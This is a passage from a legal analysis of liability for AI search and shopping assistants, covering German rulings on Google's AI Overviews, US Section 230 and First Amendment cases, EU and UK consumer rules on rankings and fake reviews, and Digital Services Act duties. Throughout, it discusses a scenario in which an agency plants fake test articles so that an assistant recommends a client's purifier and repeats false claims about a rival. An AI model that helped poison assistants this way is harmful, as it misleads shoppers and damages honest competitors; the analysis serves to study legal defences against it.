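Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) ruled for Google in a trademark case. A perfume company had objected to how AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chat-like search, answered requests for "scent twins", which are cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes. The answers named sellers of imitations and linked to their websites. Sometimes Google also showed sponsored products above the text.

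EU trademark law is aimed at those who control the use of a mark and use it in their own commercial communication. The court found that Google did neither. It thought a reasonably attentive user recognises that Google has merely created a new format for search results, and doesn't expect Google to write its own content. It also found that Google had not steered the answers, because their content depended on which published information matched the request, and the perfume company had produced no evidence that Google preferred its advertisers' websites. The sponsored products did not change the court's conclusion, because the EU Court of Justice had held in 2010 that Google does not itself use a trademark when it sells advertisements linked to one.

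SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two judgments, argues that they need not conflict, because the Berlin answers stayed close to their sources whereas the Munich overview invented connections and gave advice. It adds that using a trademark is a narrower concept than making a statement. The results are compatible, but some of the reasoning is hard to reconcile. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google had no decisive influence over the result. The Munich judges also thought that users read an overview as a complete statement, whereas the Berlin judges thought that users see a summary of other people's pages, even if it doesn't expressly refer to them.

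The court's finding that Google has no influence on the choice of sources is also hard to take literally, since Google's ranking systems choose the pages that reach the model. The court probably meant that Google had not favoured particular sellers. A claimant who could show that an operator ranks paying sellers higher would have a much better case.

An online shop's assistant is also more exposed to liability than a general search engine. LG Berlin II distinguished an earlier Federal Court of Justice case about a website's internal search. In that case, the operator itself had used a trademark because it determined the results through automated analysis of customers' behaviour, and the sellers couldn't influence the list. A shop whose sellers can influence the list could try to argue that its case is different, though that would awkwardly mean admitting a weakness in its own security.

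For displaced rivals, the more serious obstacle in the Berlin judgment is its treatment of unfair competition. The perfume company lost that claim because it and Google are not competitors. Google sells no perfume and receives nothing for the links in its AI texts, so any benefit to the imitators was a side effect. The Munich publisher didn't need to be a competitor, because its claim concerned harm to its own reputation. A purifier manufacturer that the assistant leaves out can't bring the same claim, even if the answer is the operator's own statement, because the answer contains no false statement about it.

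Such a manufacturer has to show that the operator competes with it or promotes the manipulating seller's business. That should be easier to show if the operator is a shop that sells purifiers itself or earns a commission on each one sold. The Berlin judges contrasted Google with a hotel review site that also took bookings and so profited directly from them.

Antitrust law may help against a dominant search engine. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the Frankfurt Regional Court accepted that false AI texts can impede competition under certain conditions. An antitrust claim of this kind depends on the operator's market power, so it would be of little use against a small shop.

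### Appeals and a later ruling from Aachen

Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal the Munich judgment, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). It told The Decoder that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). The Decoder expects Google to cite the Berlin judgment, which the site describes as limiting Google to indirect liability. But the perfume company in the Berlin case had expressly said that its claim was not about inaction after a complaint, so the court did not decide what Google must do after receiving a complaint.

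No appeal ruling in either case appears to have been published by early December 2026. Both are interim proceedings, which under German law end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could hear the disputes only after a full trial. It may address the question sooner in another case. Vetrugno reports that the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled on a similar duty under unfair competition law in May 2026 and gave permission to appeal.

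The Munich reasoning has spread. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order that the Aachen Regional Court issued on 24 September. Google's AI Mode had attributed to a doctor a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes that all concerned a different former professor. The doctor complained on the day he found out, and Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in mid-September also failed. The court prohibited the answers less than four weeks after his first complaint.

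The court relied on the Munich judgment and on the two ignored complaints. It remarked that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, the AI would have found that the statements were wrong. The order adds less to the Munich judgment than it might seem, because the BGH had already given obvious confusion of two people as an example of a violation that a search engine must act on after notice. In both cases, moreover, the AI itself had made the mistake.

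### When the answer repeats a planted lie

Neither the Munich court nor the Berlin court decided what happens when an AI answer accurately reports a false source, which is the usual situation when someone manipulates a ranker with planted articles. Suppose the agency's invented test reports that the manufacturer's purifier gives off harmful ozone and that the client's machine removes twice as much dust. The assistant repeats both claims. Like the publisher, the manufacturer can sue over a statement about itself, because the ozone claim damages its reputation. However, only some of the Munich court's reasons apply to this case.

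| Reason in the Munich judgment | If the answer accurately repeats a planted lie |
|---|---|
| The AI used its own words and structure | Still applies, but less so if the answer names and quotes the source |
| The operator controls the AI | Still applies |
| Users can manage without AI summaries | Still applies |
| No source contained the claim | Falls away |
| The operator could compare the answer with its sources | Falls away, since the comparison would confirm the lie |
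| The victim had no one else to sue | Falls away in law, though the agency may be impossible to find |

A less noticed part of the judgment would help the manufacturer most. The overview had also accused the publisher of demanding payment from customers who had already paid and of being unreachable by phone. Google pointed to similar complaints on review sites. LG München I replied that reviews by unknown users don't establish that a claim is true, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the claims in any way. Because the claims were damaging, Google had to show that they were true. Google had made the claims its own by composing new statements from them.

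A planted article looks much the same to an operator as an anonymous review. On this reasoning, an operator that presents unverified accusations as fact bears the risk that they are false, whoever wrote them. But the court also noted that the overview's statements didn't appear word for word in the reviews, so an answer that closely follows its source would be a harder case.

The manufacturer should also check whether the repetition is faithful. A model may drop the attribution that would have warned readers, as happened with the tour operator's invented review figures in the test by Caville and colleagues. Answers based on several planted articles also often add claims. If ten articles each praise a purifier, the answer may say that "reviewers agree that this is the best purifier", even if none of the articles said so. The Apollo-9 articles did include invented industry rankings, but a chatbot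 that compares the wristband with real products and puts it second has produced its own list. When a chatbot makes additions like these, the reason to which the Munich judges gave the most weight applies again.

The operator can reasonably reply that courts are supposed to be cautious about finding that a service has adopted someone else's content, and that the answer shows where the claim came from. The victim can sue the agency, which is clearly liable, though its address may be hard to find. A computer can check an answer against its sources in seconds, but establishing whether a purifier gives off ozone takes a laboratory. If an operator were liable for every false source, it might refuse to repeat any product criticism, including an honest reviewer's discovery that a product is dangerous. The Berlin judges' view that an answer depends on what third parties have published fits this case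 better than a case involving an invented connection.

A German court would probably choose something close to the autocomplete rule. The answer would count as the operator's own content, but the operator would have to check it only after receiving a specific complaint, whether or not the alleged violation was obvious. LG München I was prepared to consider this limit, and the Aachen order is consistent with it. The rule would also preserve the distinction between an error that the operator's system created and one that an outsider deliberately inserted.

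Under that rule, the manufacturer could get the ozone claim stopped fairly quickly if its complaint identified the false sentence and included proof, such as a laboratory report. Removing one planted page might not be enough, because copies elsewhere could lead the assistant to repeat the claim, and the operator's duty after a complaint extends to similar violations. Compensation for the months before the complaint would depend on negligence, which would be difficult to prove if the invented test was believable. That result is hard on the manufacturer if the agency has disappeared, but the alternative is to make operators liable for repeating false claims from the web even when they weren't negligent.

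### American cases about rankings

US courts have mostly treated rankings as a matter of free speech. In the first important case, the claimant was Search King, an Oklahoma company that was closer to a manipulator than to a victim. Google's PageRank system scored websites partly by the links they received from other sites, so a link from a high-scoring site was valuable. Search King ran a network that arranged advertising links on such sites and based its prices partly on their scores. Google then lowered the scores of Search King and its network, and Search King sued for interference with its contracts.

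A federal trial court dismissed *Search King v. Google* in 2003. It held that a PageRank score is an opinion about how important a website is, that nobody can prove such an opinion true or false, and that the First Amendment protects it even if Google lowered the score deliberately.

KinderStart, a directory and search engine for parents of young children, sued Google after losing most of its traffic in 2005, and a California federal court dismissed its claims in *KinderStart v. Google*. On defamation, the court distinguished a provably false statement about a website from an unfavourable opinion of its importance, and KinderStart had not identified a provably false statement. In *Langdon v. Google* (2007), a man whose websites attacked North Carolina officials and the Chinese government sought an order requiring search companies to carry his advertisements and rank his sites prominently.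 A Delaware federal court refused because the order would compel the companies to speak. In 2017 a Florida court similarly protected Google's removal of more than 200 websites belonging to e-ventures, a search-optimization company.

All of these claimants objected to the operator's own decisions, and two of them were businesses that influenced search results. The cases therefore give operators considerable freedom to punish manipulation. They are less informative about a rival that loses its place because someone fooled the operator. They are also trial-court decisions, which don't bind other courts.

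The Supreme Court gave the free-speech argument more support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate content. The majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. It left open whether this applies to an algorithm that only responds to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett doubted whether the protection would extend to choices a company has handed over to AI. An operator whose ranker followed a manipulator's hidden command would have some difficulty presenting the result as its own editorial judgment.

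LG München I was less receptive to a similar argument. It accepted that Google can invoke freedom of opinion, but gave this little weight because an algorithm produced the text, which did not express anyone's conviction and was mainly part of Google's business.

### Section 230 and AI-written answers

The other American defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from another content provider. A content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Unlike Article 6 of the DSA, Section 230 has no general exception for a service that ignores a complaint. A federal appeals court ruled this way in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), and other courts have followed it.

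The closest precedent for a displaced rival is *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019). Fourteen locksmith companies complained that scam locksmiths were flooding search results with false local addresses, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo displayed as pins on their maps. Some scammers gave only a vague location, which the search engines converted into an exact pin. The locksmiths argued that these pins were new content. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed because a neutral process had derived the pins from the scammers' information. Section 230 barred the whole case, including a false-advertising claim.

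Other courts have protected similar transformations. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a court held that Google was immune for a search preview that ran two court cases together, putting a man's name beside the words "indecency with a minor". In *Kimzey v. Yelp*, decided the same year, a court held that converting users' reviews into a star rating did not make the rating Yelp's own content.

An AI-written answer goes further than a map pin or a star rating. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI can generate content that does more than select or digest what others wrote, and that Section 230 wouldn't protect it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said it does not cover generative AI. The opposing view is that a summary is still other people's information in shorter form. Many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes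 the content unlawful, as a model plainly does when it invents a fraud allegation.

Under that test, the operator's defense is strongest when someone else planted the lie. If the agency invented the ozone claim and the assistant only rephrased it, the agency supplied what made the statement unlawful. The manufacturer would have to show that the assistant added something material, such as by dropping a source's attribution or turning several fake reviews into a confident consensus. Even then, a court that followed the locksmith case might treat the change as another neutral transformation. The sensible German approach of complaining first and suing later would achieve little if Section 230 applied, because the operator would still be immune after reading the laboratory report.

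No US appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers AI-written answers. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on grounds other than Section 230: the journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT had warned of possible errors, and Walters had not shown fault or loss. So an operator can win in the United States even if the statement is its own. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google the same year over an AI Overview that wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Those facts are closer to the Munich case than to a planted lie, so a ruling for Wolf River would not necessarily help the purifier manufacturer.

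### Putting items in order and describing them

Courts disagree about whether ordering alone is the operator's own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The court reasoned from *Moody* that if choosing and arranging videos is the platform's own expression, Section 230 doesn't protect the platform for it. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held instead that Section 230 protected Facebook's algorithm for ordering posts.

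*Anderson* may not help much with AI rankers that respond to a question, because the Third Circuit suggested that TikTok might have had a stronger defense if the girl had found the video by searching for it. A shopper who asks for a good purifier has also made a request, although not for a particular product.

The two American defences are also hard to combine, because the operator has to argue that the ranking is other people's content for Section 230 and that it is the operator's own for the First Amendment. A New York appeals court found in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) that the platforms won on either view. That case concerned the promotion of racist material before a mass shooting. Its reasoning is less convincing when applied to a false statement about a product, because the First Amendment gives false commercial claims little protection.

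If the purifier assistant only lists five machines, the manufacturer has little to challenge in either country, because the order is a judgment of relevance or quality and nobody can prove that fourth place is false. If the assistant adds that the first machine removes 99% of dust, it makes a factual claim that a laboratory can test. In Germany that claim is probably the operator's own statement, while in the United States it is disputed whether Section 230 protects the operator from liability for it.

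"This is the best purifier" lies between fact and opinion. LG München I held that the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices was an opinion, but prohibited it because the overview had based it on a false connection with other companies. The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a speaker can be liable for an opinion that implies false facts. The manufacturer should therefore challenge the invented test behind a recommendation rather than the recommendation itself.

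This gives operators a bad incentive to leave out reasons, because a recommendation is safer for them when it contains less that anyone can prove false. Shoppers would still see the same manipulated purifier in first place, but with no test result to make them suspicious.

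## What consumer law requires of the operator

If a shop's AI assistant recommends a purifier without giving reasons, a rival has no false statement to challenge, but the shop still has duties to its customers. EU and UK consumer law covers how operators explain their rankings, label paid placements and deal with fake reviews, and regulators can enforce these duties without proving that a rival lost money. But most of these duties concern what the operator does to its own ranking, because lawmakers were mainly worried about operators that sell placements.

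### Four checks under EU law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive contains four relevant rules, which the purifier shop can check in order.

| Question for the shop | If yes, it must | What a claimant has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Can shoppers search the products of different sellers? | Explain the main ranking criteria and their relative importance (Article 7(4a)) | The explanation is missing or unclear, and this is likely to affect shoppers' decisions |
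| Did a seller pay for an advertisement or a higher place? | Disclose this clearly (Annex I, point 11a) | The payment and the lack of a clear label |
| Does the shop show customer reviews? | Say whether and how it makes sure that the reviewers bought or used the product (Article 7(6)) | The information is missing or unclear, and this is likely to affect shoppers' decisions |
| Does it say that the reviewers are real customers? | Take reasonable and proportionate steps to check (Annex I, point 23b) | The statement and the lack of such steps |

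The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, "irrespective of the technological means used". An assistant that names three purifiers out of 200 is ranking them, even if it writes a paragraph rather than a list. The shop must explain the ranking in a section that shoppers can reach directly from the results. The explanation can be general, because the preamble to the 2019 amendments says traders need not disclose their algorithms.

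Even a general explanation is hard to write honestly when the shop uses a language model. The shop knows which product data and reviews it gives the model, but nobody set the weight the model gives to each. The shop could estimate these weights by removing the ratings or prices and measuring how much the recommendations change.

An accurate explanation of a shop's ranking does not protect shoppers from manipulation. If the shop says that customer ratings count heavily, that remains true when an agency has bought half of them. Article 7(4a) requires the shop to disclose its criteria, but not to ensure that the evidence it uses to apply them is genuine.

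General search engines are exempt from Article 7(4a) because the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, known as P2B, already requires them to publish their main ranking criteria. P2B also requires marketplaces to explain their criteria to sellers. Both kinds of operator may withhold information that would, with reasonable certainty, help someone deceive consumers by manipulating search results, so they can keep the details of their defences secret. If a search engine demotes or removes a site after someone complains, P2B lets the site's owner ask to see the complaint, which would help a company whose competitor had reported it falsely.

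The ban on unlabelled paid placements covers indirect payments, such as a higher commission for a better position. But the preamble describes payments to the provider of the search function, so a seller's fee to an outside GEO agency probably doesn't count. These two kinds of payment are easy to confuse. OECD's *AI-Generated Content Embeds Undisclosed Ads and Exposes Personal Data in China*, an incident summary written by AI, says that AI platforms embed undisclosed paid advertisements, but attributes the advertisements to businesses that use GEO. If those businesses paid only their agencies, the platforms had sold no placements to label.

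The review rules also leave gaps. The shop can comply with Article 7(6) by saying that it does not check its reviews. If it says that they come from real customers, it must check, and could do so by accepting reviews only from accounts with a matching order. That would stop invented customers but not a reviewer whose purchase the agency refunded. It is less clear whether the duty to check applies when the assistant writes that "customers praise the quiet motor". A shopper would probably take this to mean that real customers had said so, which would trigger the duty, but no court appears to have decided the point.

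### The British duty to act against fake reviews

In the UK, the shop must check reviews even if it openly says that it doesn't. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a business that publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep out and remove fake reviews and those that conceal a reward. This duty and the ban on commissioning fake reviews both took effect in April 2025.

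The duty also covers false or misleading information derived from reviews or influenced by them. This clearly includes star averages and, judging by the wording, also AI summaries of reviews and "top rated" lists. If an agency's 500 bought reviews put a purifier at the top of such a list, the shop may have to correct the list as well as delete the reviews.

In its guidance, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) expects businesses to have a clear policy, assess their risks, look for suspicious reviews, investigate them and act on what they find. A shop does not break the law merely because one convincing fake review gets through. A large marketplace has to do more than a small shop. An operator that already uses software to spot groups of linked accounts in advertising fraud would struggle to explain why it did not use the same software on reviews.

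The best-known results came from investigations under older law. In January 2025 Google promised the CMA it would put warnings on the profiles of UK businesses that had boosted their ratings with fake reviews, and delete all reviews of repeat offenders for at least six months. Amazon made similar promises in June 2025, and also agreed to act against sellers who attach a popular product's reviews to a different product, much as Bountiful did with its vitamins. Neither company admitted breaking the law. In March 2026 the CMA opened its first review cases under the new Act, against five companies including Just Eat and Autotrader. As of early December 2026, the CMA does not appear to have fined an operator for neglecting this duty.

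American operators have no equivalent duty. The FTC's review rule does not apply to a website merely because it hosts customer reviews. A US regulator would usually have to challenge the operator's own conduct or what it told users about its reviews and rankings.

### Trivago, LendEDU and Baidu

Regulators have acted against several operators whose rankings misled people. The largest penalty was in Australia, where the hotel comparison site Trivago advertised that it would help people find the lowest price. For each hotel, it displayed one booking site's offer more prominently than the others. In January 2020, the Federal Court found that the algorithm choosing this offer gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click. In 66.8% of listings, a cheaper offer was available than the one displayed most prominently.

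In April 2022, the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had suggested A$15 million at most. The penalty was less than the A$58 million or so that Trivago accepted it had earned from clicks on offers that weren't the cheapest. Trivago also accepted that its users had overpaid by about A$38 million. It was also one of six booking sites that promised the CMA in 2019 to tell British users when commission affected the order of results.

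LendEDU, an American website that compares student loans and other financial products, described its rankings as "objective" and "unbiased". The FTC alleged in 2020 that lenders could pay for higher ranks and star ratings. It also alleged that about nine in ten of LendEDU's reviews on an outside review site came from its employees or their families, friends and other associates. LendEDU settled, agreeing to pay $350,000 and to stop misrepresenting its rankings, so no court ruled on the allegations.

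China tightened its rules after the death of Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with a rare cancer. He had found a Beijing hospital through a paid result on Baidu, China's largest search engine, and his family spent more than 200,000 yuan on an experimental treatment there that did not work. He wrote about the search result before he died in April 2016. Government investigators concluded that Baidu relied too heavily on payment when it ranked results and did not label advertisements clearly enough. They ordered it to give more weight to advertisers' credibility and to limit advertisements to 30% of a page. Baidu also promised a fund of 1 billion yuan for users who lost money to fraud.

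National rules followed within months. Search companies had to check paying clients' qualifications, limit the share of paid results and label each one. Advertising rules from 2023 still require the word "advertisement" on paid rankings. But a business that hires a GEO agency is not the search company's client, so the duty to check clients does not cover it.

Trivago and Baidu took money that affected their rankings, and the FTC accused LendEDU of the same. The purifier shop took nothing from the agency for its assistant's recommendation and did not know about the planted pages. The Trivago judgment is still useful to a claimant because the court found that the website's display suggested the top offer was the cheapest or better in some other way. A shopper could draw the same conclusion from an assistant's first choice, no matter who distorted it.

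### Can an operator mislead users if outsiders fooled it?

Suppose the shop's assistant calls its first choice "the best purifier for you", and the shop knows that planted pages often determine its purifier recommendations. The case against the shop is that "best" implies a comparison on merit. Shoppers can't see which pages influenced the answer, but the shop can investigate. If it keeps presenting the results as a fair comparison, it is making a claim about its own service that it has reason to disbelieve. It also benefits, because shoppers who trust the assistant buy more.

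The shop can reply that the agency deceived it too, that "best" is an opinion, and that everyone knows recommendations can be wrong. It can add that every large ranker is manipulated to some extent, so if general awareness of this were enough for liability, no operator could call its results relevant. A detailed warning could also show manipulators which tricks work.

Australia's High Court accepted a related defence in *Google v ACCC* (2013). Some of Google's sponsored links misled people because clicking one company's name took them to a competitor. The court held that Google itself had not misled anyone, because advertisers had written the links and ordinary users would understand that. The purifier shop has a weaker defence if its assistant writes the recommendation in its own words and does not say where the claims came from.

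In the EU, a false claim that is likely to mislead consumers is an unfair practice even if the trader was careful. The EU Court of Justice held this in *CHS Tour Services* (2013), where an Austrian travel agency advertised that certain hotels were available exclusively through it. The hotels had agreed to this by contract but then broke the agreement without the agency's knowledge. So if the purifier assistant says that a machine "won an independent test" and the test is invented, a consumer association could get an order to stop the claim without proving that the shop was careless. The rule is harder to apply to "best", which may not be false in the same way as "exclusive".

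In the United States, an operator's liability can depend on its own promises. Roomster, a website for finding rooms and flatmates, advertised its listings as verified. The FTC and six states alleged that it hardly checked them, and that investigators had posted a fake listing with a post office's address. In 2023 a New York federal court let the case proceed despite Section 230, because the promise of verification was Roomster's own statement. Roomster later agreed to pay $1.6 million in a settlement that also covered reviews it had allegedly bought.

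The FTC alleged that the dating company Match encouraged people to subscribe by telling them about messages from accounts it had already flagged as probably fraudulent. A Texas federal court dismissed those claims in 2022 because the messages came from other people. In the United States, an operator's knowledge of fraud may therefore not be enough to make it liable if the claim depends on outsiders' content, and a claimant should focus on what the operator said about its own checks.

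### What the operator said and what it knew

The more precise the operator's claim, the less a claimant should have to prove about what the operator knew. In the EU, four versions of the purifier recommendation would probably lead to different results.

| What the shop tells shoppers | What it knows | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| "You may like this purifier" | Outsiders sometimes game AI rankers | No breach |
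| "The best purifier for you" | Its own tests show that planted pages often decide purifier answers | A serious case, but no clear precedent |
| "Top rated by verified buyers" | It doesn't check purchases | A breach, even if it knows of no particular fake |
| "Winner of an independent test" | It is unaware that the test is invented | An order to stop, but damages usually only if the shop was careless |

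The second version is the hardest to judge. If the shop has only read that chatbots are easy to fool, that should not be enough to make "best" misleading, because the shop learns little from it about its own purifier results. A test showing that planted pages put one machine first in 40% of answers is much more specific, as is a rival's complaint that identifies the pages and proves the comparison tests never took place. If the shop leaves the recommendation unchanged after receiving such evidence, it can no longer claim to be only a victim.

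Carelessness is harder to prove without a complaint or an internal test. A claimant could argue that a shop was careless if it switched off a review filter to save money, ignored a sudden burst of five-star reviews or a published warning such as the Podqi test, or promised independent advice without testing the assistant. A shop that tested its assistant, removed what it found and still missed a believable article was probably careful enough.

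The amount also depends on when the shop learned of the manipulation. In the example, 2,000 buyers a month each lose €30. If the shop receives proof and takes three months to act, buyers lose another €180,000. These losses are easier to attribute to the shop than the earlier ones.

The operator does not have to shut down the assistant in the meantime. It could stop naming a best purifier, show several machines with their measured performance, or tell shoppers that it is investigating suspicious reviews. A standard footnote saying "AI can make mistakes" would do less, because shoppers would not learn from it that someone may have planted the evidence.

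### Labels for commercial influence

Operators could also warn shoppers when an answer relies on promotional material. Freshfields, a law firm, refers to the need for transparency both when a chatbot's response includes sponsored content and when it is "based on" such content. This is broader than the EU ban on unlabelled paid placements, since a chatbot may rely on a sponsored article even if its operator received no payment for doing so.

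Wen and colleagues propose that an operator add a label only if a page carries a clear commercial signal, such as an affiliate link, a link tagged as sponsored in its code, or structured data about who funded the page. The page must also be among the sources the model received, or the answer must cite it to support an important claim. The operator would measure how often its labels are right and how many commercial sources they miss, and adjust the system as sellers change their tactics. Wen and colleagues also want lawmakers to clarify that hidden commercial influence in an AI answer can be deceptive marketing.

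Critics of such labels argue that they can't be reliable. A system that labels more pages catches more advertising but also marks more independent articles by mistake. A label can also make readers distrust accurate information, because a commercial connection is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. These critics say operators should instead improve ranking and act against spam.

Wen and colleagues reply that errors are a reason to label cautiously, and that hiding all commercial influence would be worse. They suggest testing different wordings on users and adding a note that a commercial connection does not make a claim wrong. They also point out that defences against false content do not address accurate promotion, which is a good argument for labels in a case like the Qingdao boiler maker's, where the articles may have been true.

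The proposal works less well against people who hide the payment. Suppose an assistant draws on 30 promotional pages about purifiers. Honest publishers have marked 20 of them as sponsored, and an agency has planted the other 10 unmarked. A system that reads the markings perfectly will label the 20 and miss the 10. Shoppers may then trust the planted pages more because they have no label. Wen and colleagues recognise that sources benefit from concealment, and want operators to demote those with undisclosed commercial ties. But the operator would have to find those ties first, and such pages lack the clear signals that make the labels reliable.

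Labels are still useful for affiliate websites and ordinary sponsored articles, provided the operator doesn't suggest that everything unlabelled is independent. They would also affect liability, because an operator whose software reads a "sponsored" tag and then drops it from the answer can hardly claim that it couldn't have known about the payment.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It keeps the substance of the directive, including the general rules on misleading conduct and the list of banned practices, so the four checks should remain much the same.

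Enforcement would change more. The Commission could itself investigate widespread infringements, which it now has to leave to national authorities, and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal would also prohibit traders from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A claimant could argue that a shop breaks this rule if it runs an assistant knowing that planted pages decide the answers. A court might instead limit the rule to tricks in the interface itself, such as a hidden cancel button.

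The Commission could add new deceptive designs to the blacklist without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole list, not just digital practices. They leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents buy for them.

Article 26 of the proposal covers software agents that can conclude contracts for a consumer. The consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, some or none. Whatever the consumer chose, the agent would have to disclose if its provider receives payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, and ask for confirmation in those cases. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) compares this to a human agent's duty of loyalty.

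That safeguard would not help against the purifier agency, which pays the provider nothing. An agent with no conflict of interest could still read the invented tests and order the purifier before the consumer had seen a recommendation. To be protected against manipulation, the consumer would have to keep confirmation switched on and also notice that something was wrong.

The proposal is not law, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions on it. Its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Until then, operators have to follow the existing directive as each country has implemented it.

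### The planned repeal of the Platform-to-Business Regulation

The EU may repeal P2B sooner. The Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law (European Commission, *Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). P2B's ranking rules therefore still apply in December 2026.

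Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* describes the repeals as consolidating rules into other laws, mainly the Data Act, rather than withdrawing protection. This description fits the package's data laws better than it fits P2B, because the Data Act covers access to data and has no rule on how search engines rank websites. The Commission's main argument for dropping P2B is that newer platform laws, including the Digital Services Act, have largely overtaken it.

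The timing is awkward because regulators had only recently begun to use P2B. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* reports that Italy's regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms in November 2025. Booking changed its terms in January 2026, when the French regulator's deadline expired. The repeal would also affect the Digital Markets Act, which relies on P2B for its definition of a search engine, as Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*. Göhsl argues that legislators should renegotiate that Act first.

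Displaced sellers have more to lose than shoppers from repealing P2B, because it requires a marketplace to explain its ranking to sellers and lets trade associations sue if it doesn't, whereas Article 7(4a) exists to inform consumers. If lawmakers repeal P2B but keep the exemption for general search engines from Article 7(4a), neither law will require those search engines to explain their rankings.

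## What the Digital Services Act requires of large platforms

Consumer law and P2B mainly require operators to explain their rankings. The Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires the largest operators to find out whether outsiders are manipulating those rankings. Under Article 34(2) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), they must analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation" affects the risks that their services create. Bought reviews and clicks are plainly inauthentic use. Planting articles to change a search engine's answers is less obviously so, because an agency can post them on other websites without using the search engine. But it is manipulation on any ordinary reading, and the word "including" shows that the provision is not limited to its two examples.

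The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At this size, search services are called very large online search engines (VLOSEs), and marketplaces and social networks are called very large online platforms. The European Commission designates and supervises these services, and there were 28 in November 2026.

Article 34(1) requires a service to identify its "systemic risks". Article 34(2) then requires it to examine how manipulation affects those risks, but does not make manipulation a risk in its own right. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to health, minors and well-being. The fundamental rights listed in Article 34 include a high level of consumer protection (FRA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament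 and of the Council*, 2022), and a shopper misled about a purifier would have to rely mainly on that.

### From the risk report to the fine

Designated services must assess their risks every year, including those from their ranking algorithms, and the assessment must be specific to the service. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A search engine that starts putting AI-written answers above its links would struggle to justify waiting for the next annual assessment.

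Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. It lists examples, such as testing and adapting algorithms, but leaves the choice to the service. A search engine could comply by planting test pages to see whether they manipulate its assistant's answers, or by checking whether apparently separate sources share an owner.

Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks compliance at least once a year at the service's expense. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the service has a month to adopt the recommended changes or explain why it won't. Article 42 requires the service to publish the risk report, its measures to reduce those risks, and the audit within three months of receiving the audit. The public version may omit confidential information and details that would make the service less secure, which gives the service an excuse to publish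 very little. The Commission receives the full version.

Article 40 lets regulators demand data from the service and an explanation of how its ranking algorithms work. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers who meet some of the same conditions can use the service's publicly accessible data. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the vetted route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

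The displaced purifier manufacturer can't use this route, because researchers must be independent of commercial interests. It could still cite a university's published findings on how often planted pages reach shopping answers, but such studies may be slow to appear. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025. The vetted route had only opened that October, so this is an early sign.

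The Commission can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The money goes to the EU budget, not to displaced rivals or misled shoppers.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), a category that had previously included only Google Search and Bing. The Commission's list of supervised services gives ChatGPT 159.1 million monthly EU users, Bing 119 million and Google Search 364 million. OpenAI reported the ChatGPT figure itself. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI told Euractiv that its published EU figures cover only the use of ChatGPT for search, so the figure leaves out people who only chat.

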